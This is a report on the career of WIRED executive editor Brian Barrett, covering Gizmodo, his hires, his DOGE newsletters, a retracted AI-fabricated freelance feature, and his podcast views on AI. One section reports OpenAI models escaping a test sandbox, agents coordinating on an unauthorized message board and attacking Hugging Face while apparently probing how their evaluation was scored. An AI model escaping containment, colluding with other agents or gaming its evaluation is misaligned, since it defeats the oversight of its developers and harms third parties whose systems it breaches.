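# Brian Barrett: from Gizmodo to executive editor at WIRED

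## How did Brian Barrett come to edit Gizmodo and then WIRED's news?

Brian Barrett is an American technology journalist and the executive editor of WIRED, where he runs the newsroom day to day. He still held that post in April 2026, when *Wired hires editors from Business Insider, Bloomberg*, by the trade reporter Chris Roush (2026), printed Barrett's memo announcing two new editors. WIRED is an American magazine, owned by Condé Nast, about how new technologies affect culture, the economy and politics. It has been published since January 1993 and now appears in print and online.

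Before WIRED, Barrett was editor in chief of Gizmodo, which started in 2002 as a blog about gadgets and now describes its subject as technology, science and internet culture. In Barrett's time it belonged to Gawker Media, a New York blog network founded and owned by Nick Denton, formerly of the Financial Times. According to Nieman Lab, Gizmodo was the network's first site. The better-known Gawker, a blog of New York media gossip, followed later in 2002, and blogs on subjects such as sports and video games came after it. Gawker Media went bankrupt in 2016, after Barrett had left, and Gizmodo has changed owners more than once since.

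### From the Yomiuri Shimbun to Gizmodo

The earliest job in Barrett's published biographies appears to be business reporter for the Yomiuri Shimbun, Japan's largest daily newspaper. SXSW's *Brian Barrett*, his speaker page for the 2018 South by Southwest festival, and Porchlight Books' *Brian Barrett*, a bookseller's author page, both mention the job briefly, without dates. Neither page states that it came before Gizmodo, but both seem to list his jobs from latest to earliest. He also wrote outside the technology press, for Real Simple, Details and Country Living, and for the websites of The New Yorker and New York magazine.

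The year he joined Gizmodo is not clear either. By May 2014 his boss was calling him a "long-serving editor", so he was not a recent arrival.

It is easier to establish how Gizmodo's writers worked in the late 2000s. Josh Dzieza's 2015 profile for the technology site The Verge, *Why are the most important people in media reading The Awl?*, describes the early work of two of them, Matt Buchanan, who joined in 2006, and John Herrman, who joined in 2008. They wrote up to a dozen posts a day, such as an explanation of Gorilla Glass and a celebration of a computer mouse. Readers found the posts on the homepage, through RSS feeds or through links from other blogs. By 2012, when the pair left to start BuzzFeed's technology section, Facebook and Twitter were becoming major sources of readers, which changed the job of a site like Gizmodo.

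### The appointment of May 2014

Barrett got the top job at Gizmodo after a search for someone quite unlike him. In February 2013 Joe Brown, who had run Gizmodo for two years, left to become WIRED's New York editor. Denton wanted a successor with a background in design, Roush (2013) reported in *Wired hires Gizmodo editor Brown*. Denton chose Geoff Manaugh, who wrote BLDGBLOG, a blog about architecture and cities, and who promised to make Gizmodo's tone less juvenile.

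Manaugh served at most fifteen months, since Brown's departure became public in late February 2013 and Manaugh's last day was 22 May 2014. In December 2013, Andrew Beaujon (2013), who covered the media for the Poynter Institute, a journalism nonprofit, reported that Joel Johnson, a former Gizmodo editor, was returning to Gawker Media as editorial director, a post that had been empty for some time. Editors were also leaving other Gawker sites. At a company meeting in March 2014, which Poynter (2014) covered, someone writing under a film character's name asked Denton whether his failure to keep editors was intentional or regrettable.

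On 23 May Johnson and Denton each sent staff a memo, and Poynter (2014) printed both. Johnson praised Manaugh as a thinker but wrote that he "did not integrate well" with his team or the company. He announced that Barrett was now editor in chief with "full, permanent status", and that he and Barrett would expand Gizmodo's hiring. That wording suggests that Barrett had already been doing some of the job provisionally. Denton's memo also suggests this. He wrote that Barrett had "successfully managed that team remotely", called him its natural leader, and credited Johnson with "finally" appointing him.

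Denton had hoped for years for an editor who would build up Gizmodo's presence in New York, where most of its writers and video staff worked. Barrett lived in Alabama and would work remotely. Denton gave way, arguing that a national site, with editions by then doing well in Spain and Latin America, should take talent wherever it found it. This was a real concession from a company that had just parted with an editor over how he fitted in, and it is decent evidence that the existing team's confidence in Barrett counted for a lot.

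Denton added that Gizmodo had drawn 4.5 million visitors from the United States in the previous week, 80% more than a year earlier. Manaugh was still editor in chief that week, but Barrett was managing the team and may well have contributed a lot to the growth. Denton didn't say how much credit each deserved. He used the number mainly to suggest how much better Gizmodo could do "once it is properly led". His target was The Verge, which he thought was dull and could be beaten.

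### Eight months, and a parenting site

Barrett held the post for a week less than eight months. On 15 January 2015 Gawker Media combined its technology sites into one unit under Annalee Newitz, the editor of io9, its blog about science fiction and science. *Gawker combining tech news blogs* (Roush, 2015) cites a report from the technology site GigaOm that the new unit had more than 35 writers and editors, besides freelancers. The sites kept their names, but all the staff would report to Newitz, who also took over as Gizmodo's editor in chief, according to *Annalee Newitz to Institute Future Initiative at Gizmodo* (Stubby the Rocket, 2015).

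Gawker offered Barrett a different job on the technology team, but he chose to leave. Denton said he hoped Barrett would not be gone for long. Neither report gives Barrett's reasons or suggests any complaint about his work, but the reorganisation had removed his job. The GigaOm report attributed the merger to competition from The Verge, which had grown, and BuzzFeed, which had opened a technology bureau in San Francisco and which investors had recently valued at about $800 million. In a memo at the end of 2014, which Dzieza quotes, Denton also complained that Gawker's sites had become "slaves to the Facebook algorithm" and called for a return to blogging.

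Barrett's later biographies go straight from Gizmodo to WIRED, omitting his plan to launch a site with The Awl, a small, dryly funny website popular with people who worked in media. Benjamin Mullin (2015) included the plan in Poynter's daily round-up of career moves on 16 January, the day after the merger, citing Barrett's Twitter account. Dzieza described the planned site as a parenting site that Barrett would run.

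The Awl's whole network employed 13 people and usually reached about 3 million readers a month, while Denton had claimed 4.5 million for Gizmodo in a week from the United States alone, though the two figures may not have been counted in the same way. The Awl's founders had no outside investors, distrusted growth, and added sites by partnering with individual writers. Barrett would also have joined other former Gizmodo staff, though perhaps not people he had worked with. Buchanan and Herrman now edited The Awl, and another Gizmodo veteran ran its comedy site. None of Barrett's later biographies mentions a parenting site, and whether it ever opened is uncertain.

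### News editor at WIRED

The Awl plan complicates the usual date for his move to WIRED, early 2015. Dzieza's profile, published that July, still described the parenting site as something The Awl would do "soon". Barrett could have started at WIRED while the plan was still active, or the plan could have continued after he lost interest. The other evidence is a January 2024 memo by Katie Drummond, WIRED's global editorial director and top editor, printed by Roush (2024) in *Wired names Barrett its executive editor*. She wrote that he had previously spent eight years at WIRED "in a variety of editing and management roles". Eight full years would put his arrival no later than about January 2016, so 2015 is a fair estimate, but the month is unknown.

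Drummond didn't list the roles. The only well-supported title is news editor, which Barrett held by 2018. The radio station KCRW lists him as a senior editor at WIRED, but the entry is too unreliable to use because it also calls WIRED a design and technology blog in the Gawker network, which describes Gizmodo. Perhaps somebody updated his employer's name and left the rest of an old entry unchanged, in which case "senior editor" may be a Gizmodo title.

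As news editor, Barrett oversaw WIRED's daily news across all its sections and closely edited its security coverage, which includes hacking and data protection. This description comes from the SXSW page. The festival's participants supply their own descriptions, so it is probably Barrett's or WIRED's own account of the job. He also kept writing, helping to "guide and write" the daily coverage, according to his Porchlight Books biography.

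Consumer technology stayed part of his work. On the American radio programme Science Friday, he discussed robot companions, flying cars and the prospects for 5G mobile networks at the 2019 Consumer Electronics Show, the annual trade fair in Las Vegas. In another segment, he discussed a Federal Communications Commission proposal to open up the market for cable television boxes and how it might affect people who pay for TV. The programme listed him as based in Birmingham, Alabama, so he was evidently editing remotely for WIRED, which Denton had hesitated to let him do for Gizmodo.

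Barrett also wrote *LEGO The Art of the Minifigure*. The bookseller Scifier lists it as a 144-page hardback from Chronicle Books and identifies him as WIRED's news editor and the former editor in chief of Gizmodo.

Barrett had run a whole publication before he ran WIRED's news, so his career was not a steady climb from gadgets through security to a senior post. In rank, the move to WIRED was a step down, from the top of one masthead to the middle of another. How much weight the Gizmodo job should carry is debatable. He held the permanent title for less than eight months, under an editorial director who had edited the same site and an owner who wrote memos about it. But he had been managing the team before that, and he had experience running a daily technology newsroom when WIRED put him in charge of its news.

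The best evidence of how he did as Gizmodo's editor is second-hand, from Drummond, who became its editor in chief in November 2015, according to a memo from Denton that Poynter (2015) printed. In 2024 she recalled that the staff there would "fondly harken back to The Barrett Era", though she was announcing his appointment as WIRED's executive editor, when she had reason to be warm. She had arrived less than ten months after him, not the "a few years" she remembered, so many of the people she heard this from had probably worked for him.

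## What does he do as WIRED's executive editor?

Between leaving WIRED and returning in January 2024, Barrett seems to have worked for a company called SpeakEasy AI. The evidence is one line in *WIRED USA announces editorial updates* (2024), a notice from DIARY directory, a London database of media contacts. It lists his previous job as "VP of Content". Several companies have used that name or a similar one, so it is unclear which one employed him or what it made. His job title suggests that he ran whatever the company published.

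The date he left WIRED is uncertain too. If he arrived in 2015 and stayed for the eight years Drummond remembered, he left in 2023 and was away for about a year at most. Drummond did not mention SpeakEasy AI in her memo announcing his return. A job at an AI company would be worth knowing about because he now oversees reporting on the AI industry. But one line in a contacts database is weak evidence, and nothing suggests he kept any connection with the firm.

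### The job Drummond gave him

In a memo of 8 January 2024, which Roush printed, Drummond put Barrett in charge of the American and British news teams "across desks" from 16 January. A desk is a newsroom team that covers one field, such as politics or science. She wanted fast news with plenty of scoops, different enough from other outlets' coverage that readers would need it every day. She described him as eager to "get into the weeds", so she evidently expected him to work on stories as well as manage people.

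Barrett's job went beyond news from the start. In the same memo, Drummond promoted Michael Calore, a longtime WIRED editor, to the new post of director of consumer tech and culture. Calore oversaw coverage of consumer products, culture and service journalism (practical advice for readers) in both countries and reported to Barrett. Drummond planned three directors in all, and Barrett's first task was to hire the other two. Drummond had given Barrett authority in only two countries, while WIRED had eight editions around the world by early 2025, according to Newsday (2025).

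WIRED doesn't seem to have published an organizational chart, but staff memos and job titles show most of the structure. Reporters answer to the editor who runs their desk, desk editors to a director responsible for one or more desks, directors to Barrett, and Barrett to Drummond. On politics, for example, the correspondent Hugo Lowell joined in 2026 to report to Leah Feiger, the senior politics editor. Feiger presumably reports to Tim Marchman, who would then report to Barrett. *No Fanboys Need Apply* (Greenwell, 2026), an interview for the Columbia Journalism Review, introduced Marchman as senior director of science, politics and security. One exception to this structure is the deputy editor in London, who reports directly to Barrett.

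In *WIRED for the Moment*, an August 2025 interview with the media newsletter Status, Drummond said that a high-risk story often goes through three or four editors before it reaches her (Darcy, 2025). WIRED also has its own fact-checkers, and lawyers are available at all hours. She didn't mention Barrett, but an executive editor would normally be one of the last editors to see such a story.

### Whom he has hired

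Barrett's memos announcing new staff are the best evidence of what he has done as executive editor. He praises everyone in them, as is customary, but he also explains who will cover what.

On 21 April 2025, Barrett outlined WIRED's AI coverage in a memo announcing that Kylie Robison was joining as a senior correspondent. Roush (2025) printed the memo in *Wired hires Robison as senior correspondent*. Robison was to cover the business of AI, meaning what happens inside companies such as OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and to start a newsletter of scoops about them. Barrett mentioned her alongside Will Knight, who wrote about the future of AI, Kate Knibbs, who led the coverage of AI and copyright, and Reece Rogers, who reported on consumer AI products.

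Barrett didn't name anyone whose beat was AI regulation or safety. That may not mean much, since Knight's subject was broad enough to include safety and the politics desk could cover regulation. Still, three of the four beats Barrett described were about companies, copyright and products.

Robison came from The Verge, where she had just reported that OpenAI was building a social network. It is unclear whether she still works at WIRED.

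In November 2025 Barrett announced his next addition, Maddy Varner, a data journalist who had worked at the investigative outlets The Markup and ProPublica and then as a technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law. According to the memo in *Wired hires Varner as senior writer* (Roush, 2025), she would sit with the security team but work for every desk, analysing data, building tools and filing requests for government records. The role illustrates what "across desks" meant in practice, and it makes most sense under an editor who can direct work across the whole newsroom.

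He then announced four more hires within two weeks in April 2026. Lowell, the politics correspondent, came from the Guardian, where his reporting on Donald Trump's attempts to overturn the 2020 election had led a congressional committee to subpoena Trump's personal lawyers. Barrett wrote in a memo, printed in *Wired hires Lowell as senior correspondent* (Roush, 2026), that he wanted Lowell to lead WIRED's coverage of Trump and write its weekly politics newsletter. His description of the job didn't mention technology.

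Rosie Swash, who had spent 17 years at the Guardian, became deputy editor in London, a new post covering the British half of Barrett's remit. Barrett said WIRED needed someone to handle breaking news during British working hours and to build up its presence in the region (Roush, 2026, *Wired hires Swash as deputy editor in London*). He was also adding a general reporter there. Roush reported the other two hires, both senior editors, on 27 April. Brian Kahn, from Bloomberg's climate team, joined the science desk under Marchman. Sophie Kleeman, who had edited stories about the effects of data centres at Business Insider and had once worked at Gizmodo, joined the business desk under Zoë Schiffer.

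Most of these people had broken exclusive stories or edited long investigations, and Barrett gave two of them newsletters. The hiring fits a commercial argument Drummond made to Darcy. She said AI chatbots will absorb lifestyle articles and return them as bullet points but can't replicate original reporting, so that is what readers will pay for. Newsletters also reach readers directly. By September 2026, fewer readers were arriving through links from elsewhere, and WIRED was launching an app for its most loyal readers, according to *Wired launches a new global app* (Roush, 2026), which quotes Axios. Barrett seems to have been carrying out Drummond's strategy, though he may well have helped shape it.

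Some of the reporting lines may have changed since. In November 2026 WIRED hired Rebecca Greenfield of Bloomberg News as a senior director in charge of business coverage. *Wired hires Bloomberg's Greenfield as senior director* (Roush, 2026) doesn't mention Schiffer, so it is unclear whether Greenfield replaced her or will work alongside her. Marchman and Feiger still held their posts in June 2026, and Drummond still held hers in September.

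### The DOGE newsletters

Barrett also kept writing. In early 2025 he wrote mainly about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting operation that Elon Musk led inside the US government. He wrote commentary on it while others at WIRED broke the news.

Those scoops grew out of a decision Drummond made before Barrett came back. Soon after taking over in 2023, she set up a politics team of three reporters and two editors because she expected technology to flood the 2024 election with disinformation, Newsday reported. Disinformation turned out to be a smaller story than she had feared, but by then one reporter was covering Musk full time. After the election, the newsroom cultivated sources in and around federal agencies. Roush (2025), in *Wired's Drummond explains its DOGE strategy*, quoted her as saying they wanted to work out what Musk would do once Trump took office.

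Greenwell credits Marchman and Feiger with greatly expanding the politics staff and overseeing the DOGE coverage. Vittoria Elliott wrote the story that revealed the young engineers working for Musk. Elliott, Dhruv Mehrotra, Feiger and Marchman then reported that one of them, the 25-year-old Marko Elez, had access to the Treasury systems that make government payments. Nine journalists shared the byline on a longer account of DOGE's first six weeks, for which WIRED spoke to more than 150 people, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Inside Elon Musk's 'Digital Coup'* (2025). Barrett was not one of them. As executive editor, he probably helped decide who worked on what, since the nine included Knibbs and Schiffer from outside the politics team, but there is no public account of his part in the reporting.

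His own contribution was a free weekly newsletter, with most of the DOGE instalments appearing between February and April 2025. WIRED entered a set of them for the Online Journalism Awards (2025). According to the entry page, he argued that the speed of the takeover was calculated and that Musk was running the country alongside Trump like a startup, for his own gain. He also wrote about Silicon Valley's role in the government and about damage that looked impossible to reverse. The page's summary is full of praise and WIRED probably supplied it, so it is a better guide to his themes than to his influence.

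In a late February piece, Barrett went through a single week of DOGE's mistakes. Agencies had to rehire people they realised too late were essential, and DOGE claimed savings of $8 billion on a project when the real figure was $8 million. Barrett concluded that Musk was excellent at making money for himself, but that as effectively the country's chief executive he was "Very bad. Embarrassing, honestly." Newsday quoted the piece without calling it a newsletter, though its date and subject fit the series. Here Barrett added a charge of incompetence to that of self-interest. The two are compatible, since people in a hurry to cut are likely to cut things they need, but the incompetence was easier to prove because anyone could check the numbers.

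Barrett also raised the self-interest argument on a podcast with Drummond. They discussed conflicts of interest among DOGE staff, including at the federal housing department, where WIRED had found people from an AI property company and a mobile home operator. WIRED's programme notes list him as deputy editor, probably by mistake, since he had been executive editor for about a year.

The newsletters were a finalist for the 2025 award for a package of online commentary columns. The entry page lists "other" finalists beside them and does not mention a win. The nine-person feature was a separate finalist in a category for features from medium-sized newsrooms.

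It is hard to say how much the newsletters added to the coverage's success. WIRED gained 62,500 American subscribers in the first two weeks of February alone, before Barrett had published most of the newsletters, so the reporters probably deserve nearly all the credit for that growth. *How Wired is leading the DOGE coverage* (Roush, 2025) quotes the media critic Parker Molloy, who praised the reporting. She singled out stories on how Musk's allies got into the agency that manages federal property and on a resignation scheme for federal workers that resembled Musk's tactics at Twitter.

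The conservative activist Charlie Kirk accused WIRED of "doxxing" DOGE staff in its coverage, meaning publishing their personal information so that others could harass them. Jennifer Grygiel, who teaches communications at Syracuse University, told Newsday that the charge didn't fit because these people now worked for the government. Drummond insisted that WIRED was simply reporting and was not part of any resistance. Barrett's newsletters make that harder to argue to a sceptic. WIRED presented them as commentary, and his examples of error were factual, but a reader who already suspected the newsroom of bias could point out that the editor running it had called Musk an embarrassment.

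### The Margaux Blanchard article

The same spring, WIRED published a feature by a freelance journalist who appears not to exist. Someone using the name Margaux Blanchard pitched a story about couples who married in online games such as Minecraft. The editor discussed the angle and fee with the writer, as usual, and commissioned the story. Blanchard responded to the editing politely and quickly. WIRED published the piece on 7 May 2025, according to its own account, which *How Wired got duped by an AI freelancer* (Roush, 2025) quotes at length.

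Over the next several days, Blanchard couldn't supply the details that WIRED's payment system required, and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. This made an editor suspicious. The editor ran the article through two AI-detection tools, but both classified it as probably written by a human. After looking more closely at the details and corresponding further with Blanchard, WIRED concluded that the story was an AI fabrication. The head of the research desk made further checks, and WIRED retracted the story.

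About two weeks after publication, WIRED replaced the article with an editor's note stating only that the piece did not meet its editorial standards, with no mention of AI or invented people. On 21 August, Tobitt (2025), in *Wired and Business Insider remove 'AI-written' freelance articles*, reported for the trade publication Press Gazette that at least six outlets had run Blanchard's work. Jacob Furedi, the editor of a new magazine called Dispatch, had alerted Press Gazette after Blanchard offered him a story about a Colorado mining town that doesn't exist. Tobitt also couldn't match the people in the WIRED article to anyone real, including a Chicago wedding officiant said to specialise in online ceremonies. Mashable and Fast Company had already followed up the story.

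WIRED then published an explanation signed "Wired management". It admitted that the article had not had a proper fact-check or a "top edit", a final edit by someone more senior. Tobitt reported in *Wired says 'AI-written' story did not have 'proper fact-check process'* that WIRED acknowledged new contributors should generally get both. The missing fact-check seems more serious. Either the detection tools were wrong or somebody had rewritten the text enough to evade them, but the people in the story were untraceable whoever wrote it. A fact-checker who tried to phone the officiant would have had a good chance of stopping the piece.

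Neither WIRED's explanation nor Press Gazette's reports identify the editor who commissioned the article or connect Barrett with its commissioning, editing or retraction. There is also no evidence that he wrote the explanation. The evidence shows only that, as executive editor, he had some general responsibility for how the newsroom worked.

Three days after the admission, Status published the interview in which Drummond described WIRED's several layers of editors and its staff fact-checkers. Her account is consistent with the admission because she was talking about high-risk stories, and nobody would have classed a cheerful feature about Minecraft weddings as high-risk. The feature was also close to the kind of soft article she thought chatbots would soon take over. WIRED said it had taken steps to prevent a repeat but did not say what they were.

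## What has he said in public about AI and its risks?

Barrett regularly talks about AI on Uncanny Valley, WIRED's podcast, where he hosts the weekly news discussion with Zoë Schiffer and Leah Feiger. He was a host by July 2026, but it isn't clear when he started. The podcast also runs interviews, some of them by Drummond, and other staff sometimes take over the news episode, as the politics team did after the midterm elections in November. A view in an episode or its programme notes is therefore not necessarily Barrett's.

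### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The test was supposed to take place in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from outside systems. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face, Kimi K3's "DeepSeek Moment"*, a podcast episode from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the models as escaping the sandbox.

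Barrett discussed the incident on Uncanny Valley in the first week. He thought the capability was important, but he stressed that OpenAI had failed at the basic task of keeping the models isolated. He was also wary of ascribing intent to them. On this reading, the story is mostly about a company that ran a dangerous test badly, and much less about machines plotting to escape.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

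Barrett's point about isolation holds up well. If anything, the failure was worse than a sandbox escape, because the agents could also reach one another. California made a similar argument when it sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Whether OpenAI is legally responsible is a separate question. Barrett was also right about the capability, and METR's numbers add to his point because hundreds of agents working together are harder to contain than one clever model.

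Barrett's caution about intent holds up only in part. METR found no sign that the agents mainly wanted to harm Hugging Face, so anyone who assumed malice in July was wrong. But METR did think it could say something about what the agents were trying to do. Saying that an agent was pursuing information about its score doesn't require claiming that it had feelings or a will of its own. Better isolation would be enough if bad isolation were the whole problem, but if agents will also go to great lengths to find out how they are being graded, developers have to change how they train and test them too, because the next system may also have a flaw in its isolation. Barrett's caution was sensible in the first week, when very little was known, but it would be a poor reason to stop asking why so many agents joined in.

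### Are cheap models turning AI into a commodity?

In the same episode, Barrett argued that cheap open-weight models threaten the labs that charge for access to their models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run and modify it. Barrett gave the example of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and asked whether AI was becoming a commodity, a product that buyers choose on price because competing versions are about equally good.

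The threat comes from competition between hosts. Once a model's parameters are public, many companies can offer it without having to recover the cost of training it, as OpenAI and Anthropic must do with their own models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) similarly argued on 18 July that if businesses can get most of what they need from cheaper models that they control, the leading American labs may struggle to justify their prices and their enormous investments. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

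Some American companies had reasons to support the trend. Thinking Machines, the startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, debuted that week with an open-weight model that customers could adapt. Nvidia was expanding its own family of open models. It mainly sells chips, so it can gain from cheap models if they lead more people to run AI.

Kimi K3's launch shows that there was real demand for such a model and that running one is expensive. Moonshot unveiled it on 17 July and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. The company planned to release the parameters by 27 July, which would let other organisations run the model on their own computers. Dean W. Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned that a world dominated by open-weight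 models could lead to "full AI communism", which he called "a dystopian hellscape". OpenAI is one of the companies with most to lose, but his alarm suggests that people inside the paid labs took the threat seriously.

*Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, from the technology and business strategy newsletter Stratechery, makes a good objection to the idea that AI models are a commodity. Labs usually price their models by the token, a small chunk of text that the model reads or writes. But reasoning models write many tokens before they answer, and some need far more than others. A model that costs half as much per token saves the customer nothing if it uses twice as many tokens to do the job. Kimi reportedly used so many more tokens than a rival model called Sol that its price advantage disappeared. Agents also differ in how many tokens they need to finish a task. On this view, buyers should compare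 the cost of finished work, and models are not interchangeable by that measure.

Investors don't seem to have decided that AI is a commodity either. WIRED's *Why Is Everything Breaking?* (2026), the notes to an episode that Barrett and Feiger hosted on 19 November, puts Anthropic's share offering at a reported $1.5 trillion. Investors can be wrong, and a high valuation in November doesn't rule out falling prices later. So far, though, the evidence better supports Barrett's argument that cheap models put pressure on the paid labs than a yes to his question.

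### Anthropic, the Pentagon and ChatGPT's users

Anthropic came up often on the podcast in 2026, partly because it markets itself as the responsible AI company. On 29 October the hosts went through the "green, yellow, and red flags" in its share filing. The episode's title called the offering a "Doomer IPO" (a doomer is someone who expects AI to end in disaster), and WIRED's notes describe it as a test for the AI industry and the whole American economy. A week earlier, after Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, the hosts had asked why technology billionaires were suddenly feeling generous. In both episodes they looked for the interests behind a company's good intentions. But the notes don't separate the hosts' views, so they don't show which flags Barrett raised or what he thinks of leaving AI companies to regulate themselves.

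The same problem arises with the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in February. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use of its models by that Friday or lose its contract. The Pentagon also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private companies' output for national defence. A summary of WIRED's *Pentagon v. ‘Woke’ Anthropic; Agentic v. Mimetic* (2026), the episode of 26 February, calls that threat unprecedented overreach. The summary doesn't attribute this judgement to anyone, so it would be wrong to credit it to Barrett.

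That month, Barrett posted on social media about the Pentagon's action. In October 2025 he had posted about signs of mental distress among people who use ChatGPT. Both subjects involve harm or conflict that was already happening, and neither depends on a forecast about more powerful AI.

### Is WIRED too gloomy about AI?

In November 2026, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business school professor who writes about AI, criticised WIRED for covering AI more darkly than it covered the early internet. The criticism applies to Barrett, among others, as executive editor.

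WIRED probably has become darker, but the early magazine is an odd standard to hold it to. Critics at the time accused it of boosterism, according to *Optimism or Boosterism?*, a history of technology coverage from the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University. WIRED's founding executive editor, Kevin Kelly, had the title Barrett has now but a very different idea of the job. The historian Fred Turner, whom the Tow Center quotes, writes that Kelly meant WIRED to be a forum for the networks he moved in. Kelly saw his job as bringing interesting ideas together, stirring up conversations and printing them. Turner also argues that Kelly and Stewart Brand, another influential figure in those networks, blurred the line between journalism and promoting their own ideas. If the early coverage was too kind to the internet, a fair-minded magazine would look gloomy beside it. Comparing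 WIRED with other publications' coverage of the internet in the 1990s, or of AI now, would be more informative.

Mills (2026) reported in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* that Mollick complained that talk of an AI apocalypse distracts people from real and immediate risks. An editor could address this complaint by giving those risks more attention, without publishing any positive stories about AI.

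Jeff Jarvis, a longtime critic of the news media, thinks the press is too credulous about AI. *A glossary for AI cultists vs. us* (Jarvis, 2026) describes the doomers as people who build and fund AI, and who claim that they should control it because it could destroy humanity. He argues that they use words such as "safety" and "regulation" in their own sense, and that reporters repeat the words without noticing. Jarvis is too quick to treat the fear of catastrophe as a sales tactic, since plenty of people with nothing to sell share it. But he is right that a frightening article can also be gullible. A sceptical press should check companies' warnings as carefully as their promises.

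Uncanny Valley's episodes from the month to 19 November partly support Mollick. None of the 11 was mainly about something useful that AI had done. The AI stories included a defence contractor who connected a commercial AI account to a secure Pentagon system and exposed sensitive information, and a British politician taking Elon Musk's xAI to court over deepfakes. There was also an interview with New York's mayor about data centres and AI in schools. The list is fairly grim, but nearly all of it concerns the immediate problems that Mollick wants people to notice. An episode in September had covered catastrophic risks, including attacks on water supplies, bioweapons and autonomous robots.

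Barrett's own remarks support the charge less than the list does. When models broke into another company's systems, he talked about poor isolation and warned against reading intentions into software, though the incident would have suited a doom story. His argument about Kimi K3 was bad news for OpenAI's and Anthropic's shareholders, but good news for anyone who wants to use AI cheaply. On 19 November, after Microsoft, Apple, United Airlines and several others had suffered outages within a week, he and Feiger asked their colleague Sophie Kleeman what had gone wrong and why so many people had jumped to blaming hackers and AI. He is clearly hard on technology companies and their owners, including in his DOGE newsletters, but there is much less sign that he is gloomy about the technology.
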